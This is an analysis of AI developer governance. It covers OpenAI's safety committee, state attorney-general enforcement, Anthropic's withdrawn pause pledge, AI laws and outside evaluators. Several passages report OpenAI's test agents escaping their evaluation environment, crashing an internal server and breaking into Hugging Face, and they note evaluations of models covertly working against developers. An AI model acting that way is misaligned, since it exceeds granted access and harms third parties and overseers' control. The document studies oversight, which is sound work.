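In Delaware, Attorney General Kathy Jennings spent more than a year on her review and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. Under Delaware law, she represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists largely the same commitments on the board, the mission and the SSC. The duplication is useful because one state can still act if the other loses interest.

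### What a committee needs besides the right to say no

Suppose two members of a four-person committee want another month of tests on a model and the other two would release it now. The tie delays the release if the company needs a majority in favour, but lets it go ahead if the committee needs a majority to stop it. Under the second rule, late papers or a cancelled meeting can also let the release go ahead, because the committee has not voted to stop it.

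It is unclear whether OpenAI must wait for the SSC's approval before releasing a model or can go ahead unless the committee intervenes. An approval right suggests that the company must wait, and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, relaying TechCrunch, describes the SSC as having the final decision on releases. But a power to require measures suggests that the committee has to act to stop a release. The contract between the company and the nonprofit would probably settle this. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy, but the public has not seen it.

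The person who decides when a model comes before the committee also has a lot of influence. Managers can present a finished model a week before an announced launch, so the committee must either approve it or cause an expensive public delay. If the committee sees the model months earlier, a request for more tests costs the company much less. The committee should therefore be able to put a model on its own agenda at any time. The SSC's power to require particular measures also helps, because it can respond to a proposal with its own conditions, while a committee with only a veto could only refuse.

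A safety committee can only stop a release over faults it hears about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that managers report 60% of serious faults to the committee, and that it stops the release in 90% of those cases. It then catches 54% of serious faults. If it stopped the release in every case it heard about, it would catch 60%. If managers instead reported 90% of serious faults and the committee still stopped the release in 90% of those cases, it would catch 81%. The SSC's chair has the right to see what the company's board sees, but the usefulness of that right depends on what managers tell the board. Two of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 have since described how little managers sometimes told it.

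Having its own staff would let a committee check what it is told. The SSC's members are part-time directors overseeing thousands of employees, and Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence, as of September, that anyone worked for the nonprofit on overseeing the company. Kolter confirmed at the Musk trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier, and the hires it has announced work on grants and general operations. Part-time members can read reports and question managers, but they probably can't examine a model's test logs themselves. They need someone who can do that and whose career doesn't depend on the launch.

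Members also need protection from removal. The memorandum keeps the SSC's chair off the company's board but doesn't limit anyone's power to replace him or his colleagues. The nonprofit's board can presumably replace them, and most of its directors are also directors of the company. Appointing a new chair with the same formal powers might not count as a "material change" to the committee's authority, so the company might not have to warn California. A better clause would require notice, with reasons, before any member was removed.

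A veto over release cannot prevent harm that a model causes before its release. The SSC oversees "model development and deployment", which is broad enough to include training and use inside the company. Its explicit power to halt applies to releases, though a committee that can require safety measures might also be able to stop a training run.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before employees can use a research model and another before the model is released to the public. The decisions at both stages "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI staff, and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Under that wording, employees could start using a new model before the committee had considered it. An outside party that wants the committee involved at each stage should ask OpenAI to change "may be" to "must be".

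### The committee's record since 2024

When OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC that May, the committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its first four members. In August, OpenAI added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI safety. In September, Kolter became chair, Altman left the committee, and it gained the authority to delay releases. The attorneys general thus strengthened an existing committee, which was probably easier than creating one.

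At the Musk trial in May 2026, Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or data before its final review. He testified that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, rates OpenAI as compliant on this point.

This is the best public evidence that the committee has any effect, and Kolter gave it under oath. But he was describing his own work, and he said "requested", although the committee can require a delay. There is no public list of the delayed models, the reasons or the length of the delays. Two formal delays could mean that managers fix most problems beforehand because they expect the committee to find them, or that the committee seldom objects to anything important. Outsiders can't tell which is true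 without knowing how many models the committee reviewed and what it asked for.

Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in September 2026. It rated five as compliant and eight as presumed compliant, which mostly means that nothing public suggested a breach. It rated three as potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule, the supply of resources to the nonprofit, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. One was partially compliant, one was uncertain, and two were not yet due. The coalition made its presumptions in OpenAI's favour even though it had opposed the restructuring. They show how little an outsider can check, since even the contract behind the SSC's approval right was only presumed to be in place.

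The assessment's harshest criticism was of overlapping roles. At the time, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of them, Adam D'Angelo, was among the SSC's first members and runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a large OpenAI customer. The two newest directors, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, came from banks that are also OpenAI customers. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) links their arrival in July to a possible stock market debut in 2027.

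OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano's appointment, announced on 9 September, appears to have met that deadline. The OpenAI Foundation put him on the Safety and Security Committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can follow its discussions without owing its shareholders any duties. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI.

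The California text requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair (NFP is the nonprofit). Read strictly, this might mean that someone who was already a director in 2025 had to leave the company's board. Delaware's summary requires only two nonprofit-only directors within a year, and Christiano's arrival satisfies that. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the restructuring, accepts that OpenAI has met the minimum, though not the intent. Nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards.

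The first annual report on OpenAI's progress towards its mission does not seem to have appeared. Not For Private Gain found none in September and expected it soon, because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. No report has come to wide attention since. OpenAI might answer that "at least annually" sets no date for the first one, in which case the clause needed a date. The memorandum requires the report to show progress towards the mission but not to cover the SSC's decisions, so outsiders could read it and still not know what the committee had decided.

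### Where the committee stood in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face tested the oversight of models that OpenAI was still evaluating and had not yet released, so the right to halt a release would not have applied. The important decisions were whether to stop the evaluation and, later, whether to restart it.

The two employees who had emailed executives about poor monitoring before the break-in said OpenAI added no security protocols in response, according to the *New York Times* report reprinted by DT Next. Employees said Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, while Altman was not closely involved. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had internal channels for such concerns and took them seriously. The *Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to want OpenAI's full answer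 as well, though it doesn't make the emails less real.

Not For Private Gain reconstructs what happened next from OpenAI's own reports and a public talk by its researchers. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by the AI agents to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company fixed the fault and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face came days later, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

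The advice of 27 June looks worse now than it may have looked then, because responders see a lot of odd activity and most of it doesn't end in a break-in. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then the agents had brought down part of OpenAI's own systems and the company had three days to consult someone more senior.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about any of this at the time. It may have received no warning, or it may have been warned and agreed that a repair was enough. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation. InternetUA noted in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents and that OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the incident, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face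 Hack* (2026) reports, and the case might make some of the records public.

These possibilities call for different fixes. If managers didn't tell the committee, it needs a stronger right to information. If it knew and did not act, it may need different members, or staff who can explain how serious a problem is. A part-time committee could not reasonably have decided within hours on 27 June whether to stop an evaluation, but it could have set a rule beforehand that any evaluation stops when a model gets out of its test environment, and restarts only if the committee or a named delegate approves. Responders seem to have needed a reason to stop the evaluation, and this rule would have made stopping the default.

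Employees should also be able to reach the committee without going through the executives they are worried about. There is no public sign that the two who sent the emails had such a route. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October wrote to the SSC only after losing their jobs.

### Two earlier designs

OpenAI had been subject to a release veto before. Microsoft and OpenAI jointly ran a Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve the most capable models before either company deployed them. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used OpenAI's new model, GPT-4. It later confirmed that it had run small tests there with an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had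 not reviewed the tests beforehand.

Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) recounts two more episodes. In the first, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. In the second, Altman told Mira Murati that OpenAI's lawyers thought a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need the safety board's review, but the company's top lawyer told her he had not said so. These accounts come largely from people who wanted Altman gone, and he denies having been dishonest.

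If the accounts are right, nobody had to overrule the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft ran a test without asking it, and colleagues heard that it had agreed or that it had no say. The Microsoft test, which took place in India, is confirmed. It shows that a partner with a copy of a model can deploy it whatever a committee thinks. To prevent this, the engineers who switch the model on would have to refuse to do so without a signed approval. The committee should sign the approval itself, so that a chief executive's word can't replace it. The outside party can ask to see a signed approval.

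In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy violations. Facebook also accepted an order that created a privacy committee of independent directors on its board. An independent nominating committee chose the members, and only a supermajority vote could remove them, so Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled most shareholder votes, could not dismiss them alone. The committee also had to approve the appointment and removal of the officers who ran the privacy programme. An outside assessor had to gather its own evidence and report to the committee every quarter. Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally.

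The committee oversaw a programme of reviews that Facebook's own staff carried out, but it had no veto over products. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because they thought it would not change the company's incentives.

In May 2023 the FTC claimed that Facebook, by then called Meta, had breached the order. It cited gaps and weaknesses that the assessor had found in the privacy programme. It also alleged that the company had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app, and had misrepresented how much user data third-party apps could still obtain. Meta denied wrongdoing, called the move a political stunt and went to court to stop it.

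These are allegations, and some are a poor test of the committee because the order took effect only in April 2020, after the Messenger Kids problem the FTC described. The assessor's findings are more relevant. They count partly in the design's favour, because someone outside management found the weaknesses and the regulator heard about them, but they also suggest that finding problems was not enough to get the company to fix them. One of the FTC's proposed changes would add the power to stop a release, which its original design had left out. It would ban new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied.

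| | OpenAI's SSC | Deployment Safety Board | Facebook's privacy committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over a release | Can halt it | Was supposed to approve it | None |
| Protection of members | None in the memorandum | None known | Removal only by supermajority |
| Main source of information | The company | The two companies | Outside assessor and the company |
| Outside enforcement | Two attorneys general | None known | FTC |

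The SSC's strengths match the weaknesses of Facebook's committee, and vice versa. Nothing obvious prevents an outside party from asking for both sets of strengths, but each added request gives more people inside the developer a reason to refuse.

### The case that the control is an illusion

Critics of OpenAI's structure can argue that the SSC's veto has no practical force. The nonprofit can dismiss the company's directors but has little reason to, because nearly all of its own directors sit on the company's board and would be dismissing themselves. Not For Private Gain suggests that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power over the board would mostly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

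The nonprofit also has money at stake. Not For Private Gain valued the nonprofit's holding at close to $200 billion in September 2026, and the nonprofit has a warrant for more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that this rewards speed and could influence the SSC's decisions. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. That is an odd description of a body that can stop a release, though he was answering a question about research staff and may have been speaking loosely.

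The events of November 2023 also seem to support the critics. The directors clearly had the right to dismiss Altman, but staff and investors pressured them into reinstating him. A committee of the same nonprofit might face similar pressure to back down if it stopped the release of an important product.

But employees have much less to lose from a delay than they did from the dismissal. In 2023 they thought they might lose their company and a large payout, while a month's wait for one model would leave most of them with their jobs, colleagues and shares. Kolter's testimony fits this, because the committee delayed models and, on his account, met no resistance. If the committee indefinitely halted OpenAI's main product just before the company sold shares to the public, employees' potential losses would be closer to those of 2023, and there is no evidence in the record that the committee could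 withstand the resistance that might follow. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't settle whether it could, since DT Next attributes that decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers, and the SSC's part in it is unknown.

The directors in 2023 also lacked the support that the SSC now has. Two attorneys general can ask a court to enforce the agreements, and a rule forbids directors from weighing a delay against shareholders' profits. A chair who expected that support would have less reason to give in.

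Christiano's appointment is some further evidence against the view that OpenAI wants only a rubber stamp. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three. He added that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable. If OpenAI had wanted an easy vote, it could have found one elsewhere. But the *OpenAI Report Card* says the timing, in the middle of an uproar over safety, looks like public relations. Christiano is also just one member of a committee, and he himself wrote that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

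By that standard, the committee can probably impose short delays, but whether it can impose a long and expensive halt is unproven. There is no public evidence that it controlled how OpenAI tested its models before July 2026. More evidence would be easy to produce. Not For Private Gain has asked the attorneys general to require that each SSC decision be recorded in writing when it is made, which would show whether the members considered only the mission. OpenAI could also publish the number of reviews, delays and refusals each year without revealing anything useful to a rival.

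The planned sale of shares makes this more urgent. Once the public can trade them, the directors would know that halting a release could immediately cut the company's value. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights will survive the sale. The attorneys general should get that confirmation, and a copy of the clause, before the shares go on the market, because a dispute with either attorney general could still delay the sale.

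## Obligations that do not depend on internal consent

California and Delaware can go to court if OpenAI weakens its safety committee. Most safety commitments have no such protection, and a developer can repeal them through the same internal process that created them. Anthropic repealed one of the industry's best-known safety promises this way in February 2026.

### How Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge

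Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic pledged to pause training or delay release if it became able to train a more dangerous model before it had the matching safeguards. But even the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an emergency, such as a reckless rival racing ahead. From October 2024, the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

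Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest safeguards are now only recommendations to the industry. Anthropic also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals.

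The company's main reasons were that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had not followed with rules of their own, and that no single company could achieve the strongest safeguards without help. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors kept going. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

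Kaplan's argument about the effects of a lone pause is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it already had competitors. A pledge to pause is mostly useful when pausing is expensive, which is also when a rival is most likely to be close behind. Under the policy's rules, the board could approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect Anthropic's public purpose. Nobody outside had to agree, and Anthropic didn't forfeit any money by changing the policy.

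KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Later in 2026, Anthropic nevertheless delayed the training of new models by six weeks, so a developer can pause without a pledge. But Anthropic was free to skip that delay, so an outside party could not have relied on it when planning.

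### What a law changes, and what it doesn't

If a developer doesn't agree to a voluntary commitment that an outside party requests, it usually carries on as before. A law imposes a duty and a penalty for breaching it, even if the head of product or anyone else inside the developer objects.

Someone at the developer who opposes legally required safety work may still prevent it, because the company must allocate chips and time for it. The law's effect depends on how likely the authorities are to notice a failure, how large the penalty is, and whether the person who can order the work cares about the penalty.

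Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion saves $8 million by skipping a legally required test (both numbers are invented). The table compares the largest fines under three laws.

| Law | Largest fine | Chance of that fine at which skipping stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None is high enough |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None is high enough |
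| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, here $1.2 billion | 0.7% |

The American fines are too small to matter by themselves, unless one skipped test counts as several violations. Bad publicity and later lawsuits could cost the developer far more. The maximum European fine is large enough that it could deter, but regulators seldom impose it. In all three cases the company pays, so the penalty affects the head of product only if the chief executive holds him accountable.

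### What the statutes require

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets it choose most of the measures. The developer must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, so dropping a measure at least leaves a public record of the date and the stated reason. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Only the attorney general can seek fines under the law.

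A faction that dislikes a test will therefore find it easiest to keep the test out of the framework before it is published. After that, the faction can still withhold what the testers need, but this could put the company in breach. The attorney general would probably learn of a breach from the company's own reports or from an employee protected by the whistleblower rules.

The break-in at Hugging Face showed how little developers may have to report to the state. They must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to KQED, this duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside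 a test designed to provoke it. Reports go to the state and are not necessarily made public.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. An office with its own staff may notice a missed duty sooner than an attorney general who also handles fraud and pollution. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that ban out of the bill before signing it, so the product division avoided a possible legal obstacle without having to object to a regulator.

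The EU AI Act itself specifies more of what developers must do. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model and fine the provider. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, which would hurt the head of product most. An internal faction could still delay an evaluation, but the Commission could run its own if it had enough skilled staff. The main gap is that the duties apply to models on the European market, so a developer may avoid some of them by using a model only for its own research.

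None of these three laws requires a developer to get an independent evaluator's approval before releasing a model. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that some members of Congress have proposed mandatory independent security audits of the most powerful models. A federal law could also remove state protections, and the Trump administration has repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. States can also repeal their own laws, but they have to do it publicly.

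### Promises written for a regulator

If a company has to pay for breaking its published promises, its lawyers have a reason to publish fewer. Critics think OpenAI has done this. In May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework, which is now its official framework under SB 53 and also summarises its safety framework for the EU's code of practice. Its older Preparedness Framework remains in force as a voluntary policy. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of the old one and notes that OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 only if it breaks the new one.

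The texts support part of this criticism. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
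| Manipulation of public opinion | Not a tracked risk | Listed, but with no defined tiers yet |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases, for the risk of evading oversight |
| If the danger is too great | Safeguards required before release, and at the "Critical" level during development too | No release without further safeguards |

The critics are right that the new framework covers much less of what happens before a release. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally "and in some cases internally". Under the old framework, OpenAI must halt the development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Under the new one, a model with acceptable risks "may be approved for continued development", but OpenAI doesn't commit to stop developing a model whose risks are unacceptable. This is a serious omission, since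 the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

Two of the critics' other points are weaker. They say that the old framework committed OpenAI to outside testing, whereas under the new one OpenAI only "may solicit and obtain input". But the old commitment applied only when OpenAI judged that a release warranted such testing and a suitable tester was available. The critics also say that the new framework drops the responsibilities of the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff. But the group never had a veto. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the 2025 version, the group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, had already concluded that even the older policy guaranteed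 nothing.

Calling the new framework "watered-down" also overlooks what the law added. The new framework covers much smaller disasters. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in 2025. That risk reappears in the new framework, presumably because the European code requires developers to assess it. The legal document covers more kinds of harm than the voluntary one but promises less about what OpenAI will do before a release.

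OpenAI says its new framework is for meeting legal requirements, while the old one covers practices that go further. Anthropic had made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it could withdraw the pause pledge without changing the framework that California enforces.

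The timing of OpenAI's split also fits the critics' suspicion. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI broke California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI disagreed about what the framework required, and published the narrower framework three months later. The timing doesn't establish a motive, because OpenAI needed a document for European regulators anyway.

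OpenAI promised to review its voluntary framework at least once a year and to update it before any model reached the Critical level. Not For Private Gain found in September that the framework was 17 months old, and that OpenAI had declared its Astra model Critical in cyber capability without adding the missing standards. OpenAI had said in August that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework. Its safeguards for Astra may well have been good, but nobody outside the company could compare them with a standard written in advance.

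Lawmakers could reduce this side effect by setting a minimum themselves, such as requiring developers to test models before employees use them widely. A customer or investor who wants a test written into a developer's legal framework should expect the company's lawyers to resist, even if the head of product has agreed to it.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

Independent evaluators can find failures that a regulator would not hear about, but they need the developer's cooperation to gain access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give each organization different work and access.

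Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can see code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and follow-up questions about confidential information must go through the company.

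METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of how well OpenAI's monitoring works, still had no agreed scope in November. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

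The publication terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo may say how any removals affect its conclusions, and may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee said. Transluce, however, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

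Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can decide which staff the research teams meet and, in many cases, approve each team member. (Its publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright.) These limits matter, particularly for an evaluator that wants to find the person who refused a request. But "not independent at all" is too harsh for Apollo, which can tell the public what it was not allowed to see, so a manager who withholds a log would have to expect the report to mention it.

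As thezvi points out, none of the four agreed assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and promises. That is the question that matters most for a broken commitment. The closest thing to such a check is a second Transluce study, which would look at how test results affect release decisions. Both sides intend to hold it for about eight weeks in early 2027. These are short pilots, so OpenAI can keep the evaluators out afterward by not renewing them. An evaluator can also leave, and if it is allowed to explain why, outsiders would learn something from its departure.

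Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives METR's staff the same access as an employee by default, so they can ask about a problem they discover without first getting it added to an agreed list. This makes it harder for one unhappy manager to block the evaluation. But the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic has shown that it will withdraw a voluntary commitment when circumstances change.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary, so it does not make such access compulsory. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord probably still gave people inside OpenAI who wanted evaluators a useful argument, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*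 quotes the company linking the November agreements to it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On the day OpenAI signed those agreements, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued it in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the suit's two claims. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people.

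Bonta bases both claims on general laws that apply to any business. He is not suing for breach of the 2025 memorandum or directly seeking penalties under SB 53. He therefore doesn't have to prove what the safety committee knew or that the Hugging Face break-in met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, but OpenAI's consent to the memorandum also doesn't make this case easier to prove. The OpenAI Foundation is a defendant along with the company.

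Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI develop and test its models safely. He also wants it to return money gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. Misleading statements could produce a much larger total, because California courts can count each one separately. Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million under the state's consumer laws for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

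The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the California Department of Justice served a subpoena in October, and Bonta's office now says nobody knows the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports and will keep sharing information with his office. Its spokesman, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can publish a lot without answering a regulator's specific questions.

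No court has ruled on these allegations. If Bonta wins, a judge could order specific changes to OpenAI's testing, and anyone at OpenAI who obstructed them would risk putting the company in contempt of court. Such an order would be much stronger than a $2,500 fine. But a contested case may take years, and OpenAI will have replaced the models long before it ends.

The fraud claim also affects how developers make promises. A voluntary safety policy isn't enforceable as a contract with the public, but a company that advertises one and doesn't follow it may be deceiving people. This gives some force to promises that no statute covers, but it also gives developers' lawyers another reason to remove them.

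### The cap on Wells Fargo

A penalty that affects the whole company every day can put more pressure on internal opponents than an occasional fine. The Federal Reserve imposed this kind of ongoing penalty on the American bank Wells Fargo in February 2018, after staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Regulators had already fined the bank $185 million in 2016, and the bank had dismissed thousands of employees.

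The Fed found that the problem went beyond those employees. Wells Fargo had let its divisions run themselves, and the directors' own investigation in 2017 concluded that senior managers had deferred too much to the head of the retail bank, Carrie Tolstedt. In this report's terms, she had a de facto veto over attempts to control her division. The Fed ordered the bank to strengthen its board's oversight and its risk management, and to get an outside review of the changes. Wells Fargo could not grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until the Fed was satisfied.

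Under the cap, the investment bank could add $10 billion in assets only if another part of the company shrank by $10 billion. A manager who delayed the reforms in the retail bank therefore held back his colleagues in other divisions, which gave them a strong reason to complain about him. A fine would have cost the shareholders money once and left the investment bank free to grow.

The cap also avoided some of the dangers of a cut-off. Wells Fargo could keep its existing customers and branches, so it had no shrinking stock to use up and no reason to rush or act recklessly. The Fed could leave the cap in place for years because it did little damage to anyone else. When the pandemic made lending to small businesses urgent in 2020, the Fed excluded some emergency loans from the cap instead of lifting it.

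The bank expected to meet the cap's conditions within about a year, but the Fed didn't lift the cap until June 2025. A 2020 report by the majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee said that the bank's board had repeatedly let managers submit inadequate plans to regulators. Two chief executives had left by then, Tim Sloan under the cap and his predecessor before it. Charles Scharf, who took over in late 2019, replaced much of the senior management and made the regulators' demands his priority. Other regulators were also pressing the bank, so the cap wasn't the only cause of these changes. But it gave a new chief executive a strong reason to reform the bank, and he had the authority to overrule or remove people who resisted.

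An equivalent for an AI developer might limit the computing power it could use for training, or the number of customers for its newest model, until an independent reviewer confirmed that its safety committee was getting the information it needed. This limit would affect research, product and investors. The head of product, for example, would have a reason to care about weak oversight if it prevented expansion.

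A similar cap on an AI developer would face serious difficulties. The Fed supervised Wells Fargo under banking law and could read its assets from accounts the bank already had to keep. No American regulator has comparable powers over AI developers, although a court could order limits in a case like California's, and the European Commission can restrict a model in its market. Computing power is also harder to measure than assets, because a developer can rent it from several suppliers in several countries. Seven years is far too long when developers release new models every few months, so a cap would need an early review date, and perhaps a lower limit if the developer missed it.

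### Refusing to bargain at all

Some people think outside parties should not look for terms that developers can accept. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns policymakers against any plan that needs Sam Altman to say yes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if anyone uses current methods to build AI far more capable than humans, it will kill everyone. They want governments to halt the race to build it worldwide, and they think developers should have no veto.

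Part of their argument is about internal politics. If Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, they write, the company and Microsoft would oppose him and might replace him with someone who kept the money coming. If he succeeded, another company would continue the work. They also think that most leaders of AI companies are not honest enough to make deals with. (They make a partial, low-confidence exception for Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.)

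Much of the evidence from OpenAI fits the first point. Its directors couldn't keep Altman out when staff and investors wanted him back, and a chief executive who set out to close the company would presumably face at least as much resistance. Bargaining is close to hopeless if the aim is to end a developer's main business, because nearly everyone with a veto would lose more than an outside party could offer. The argument is much weaker against a request for four weeks of testing, which a chief executive can deliver, and the attorneys general negotiated real powers for a safety committee. Someone who shares the authors' view of the danger may reply that such gains are too small to matter, but that is a disagreement about AI rather than about negotiation.

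Refusing to bargain with developers doesn't remove their influence, because they can still lobby lawmakers and the officials who can block legislation. California's governor vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024, and the legislature softened SB 53 to overcome the industry's opposition before he signed it, KQED reports. New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases was dropped in a similar way. A developer that would have failed to persuade a regulator may persuade a governor who worries about jobs and tax revenue. Regulators can also become too close to the companies they oversee, especially if they hope to work for them later.

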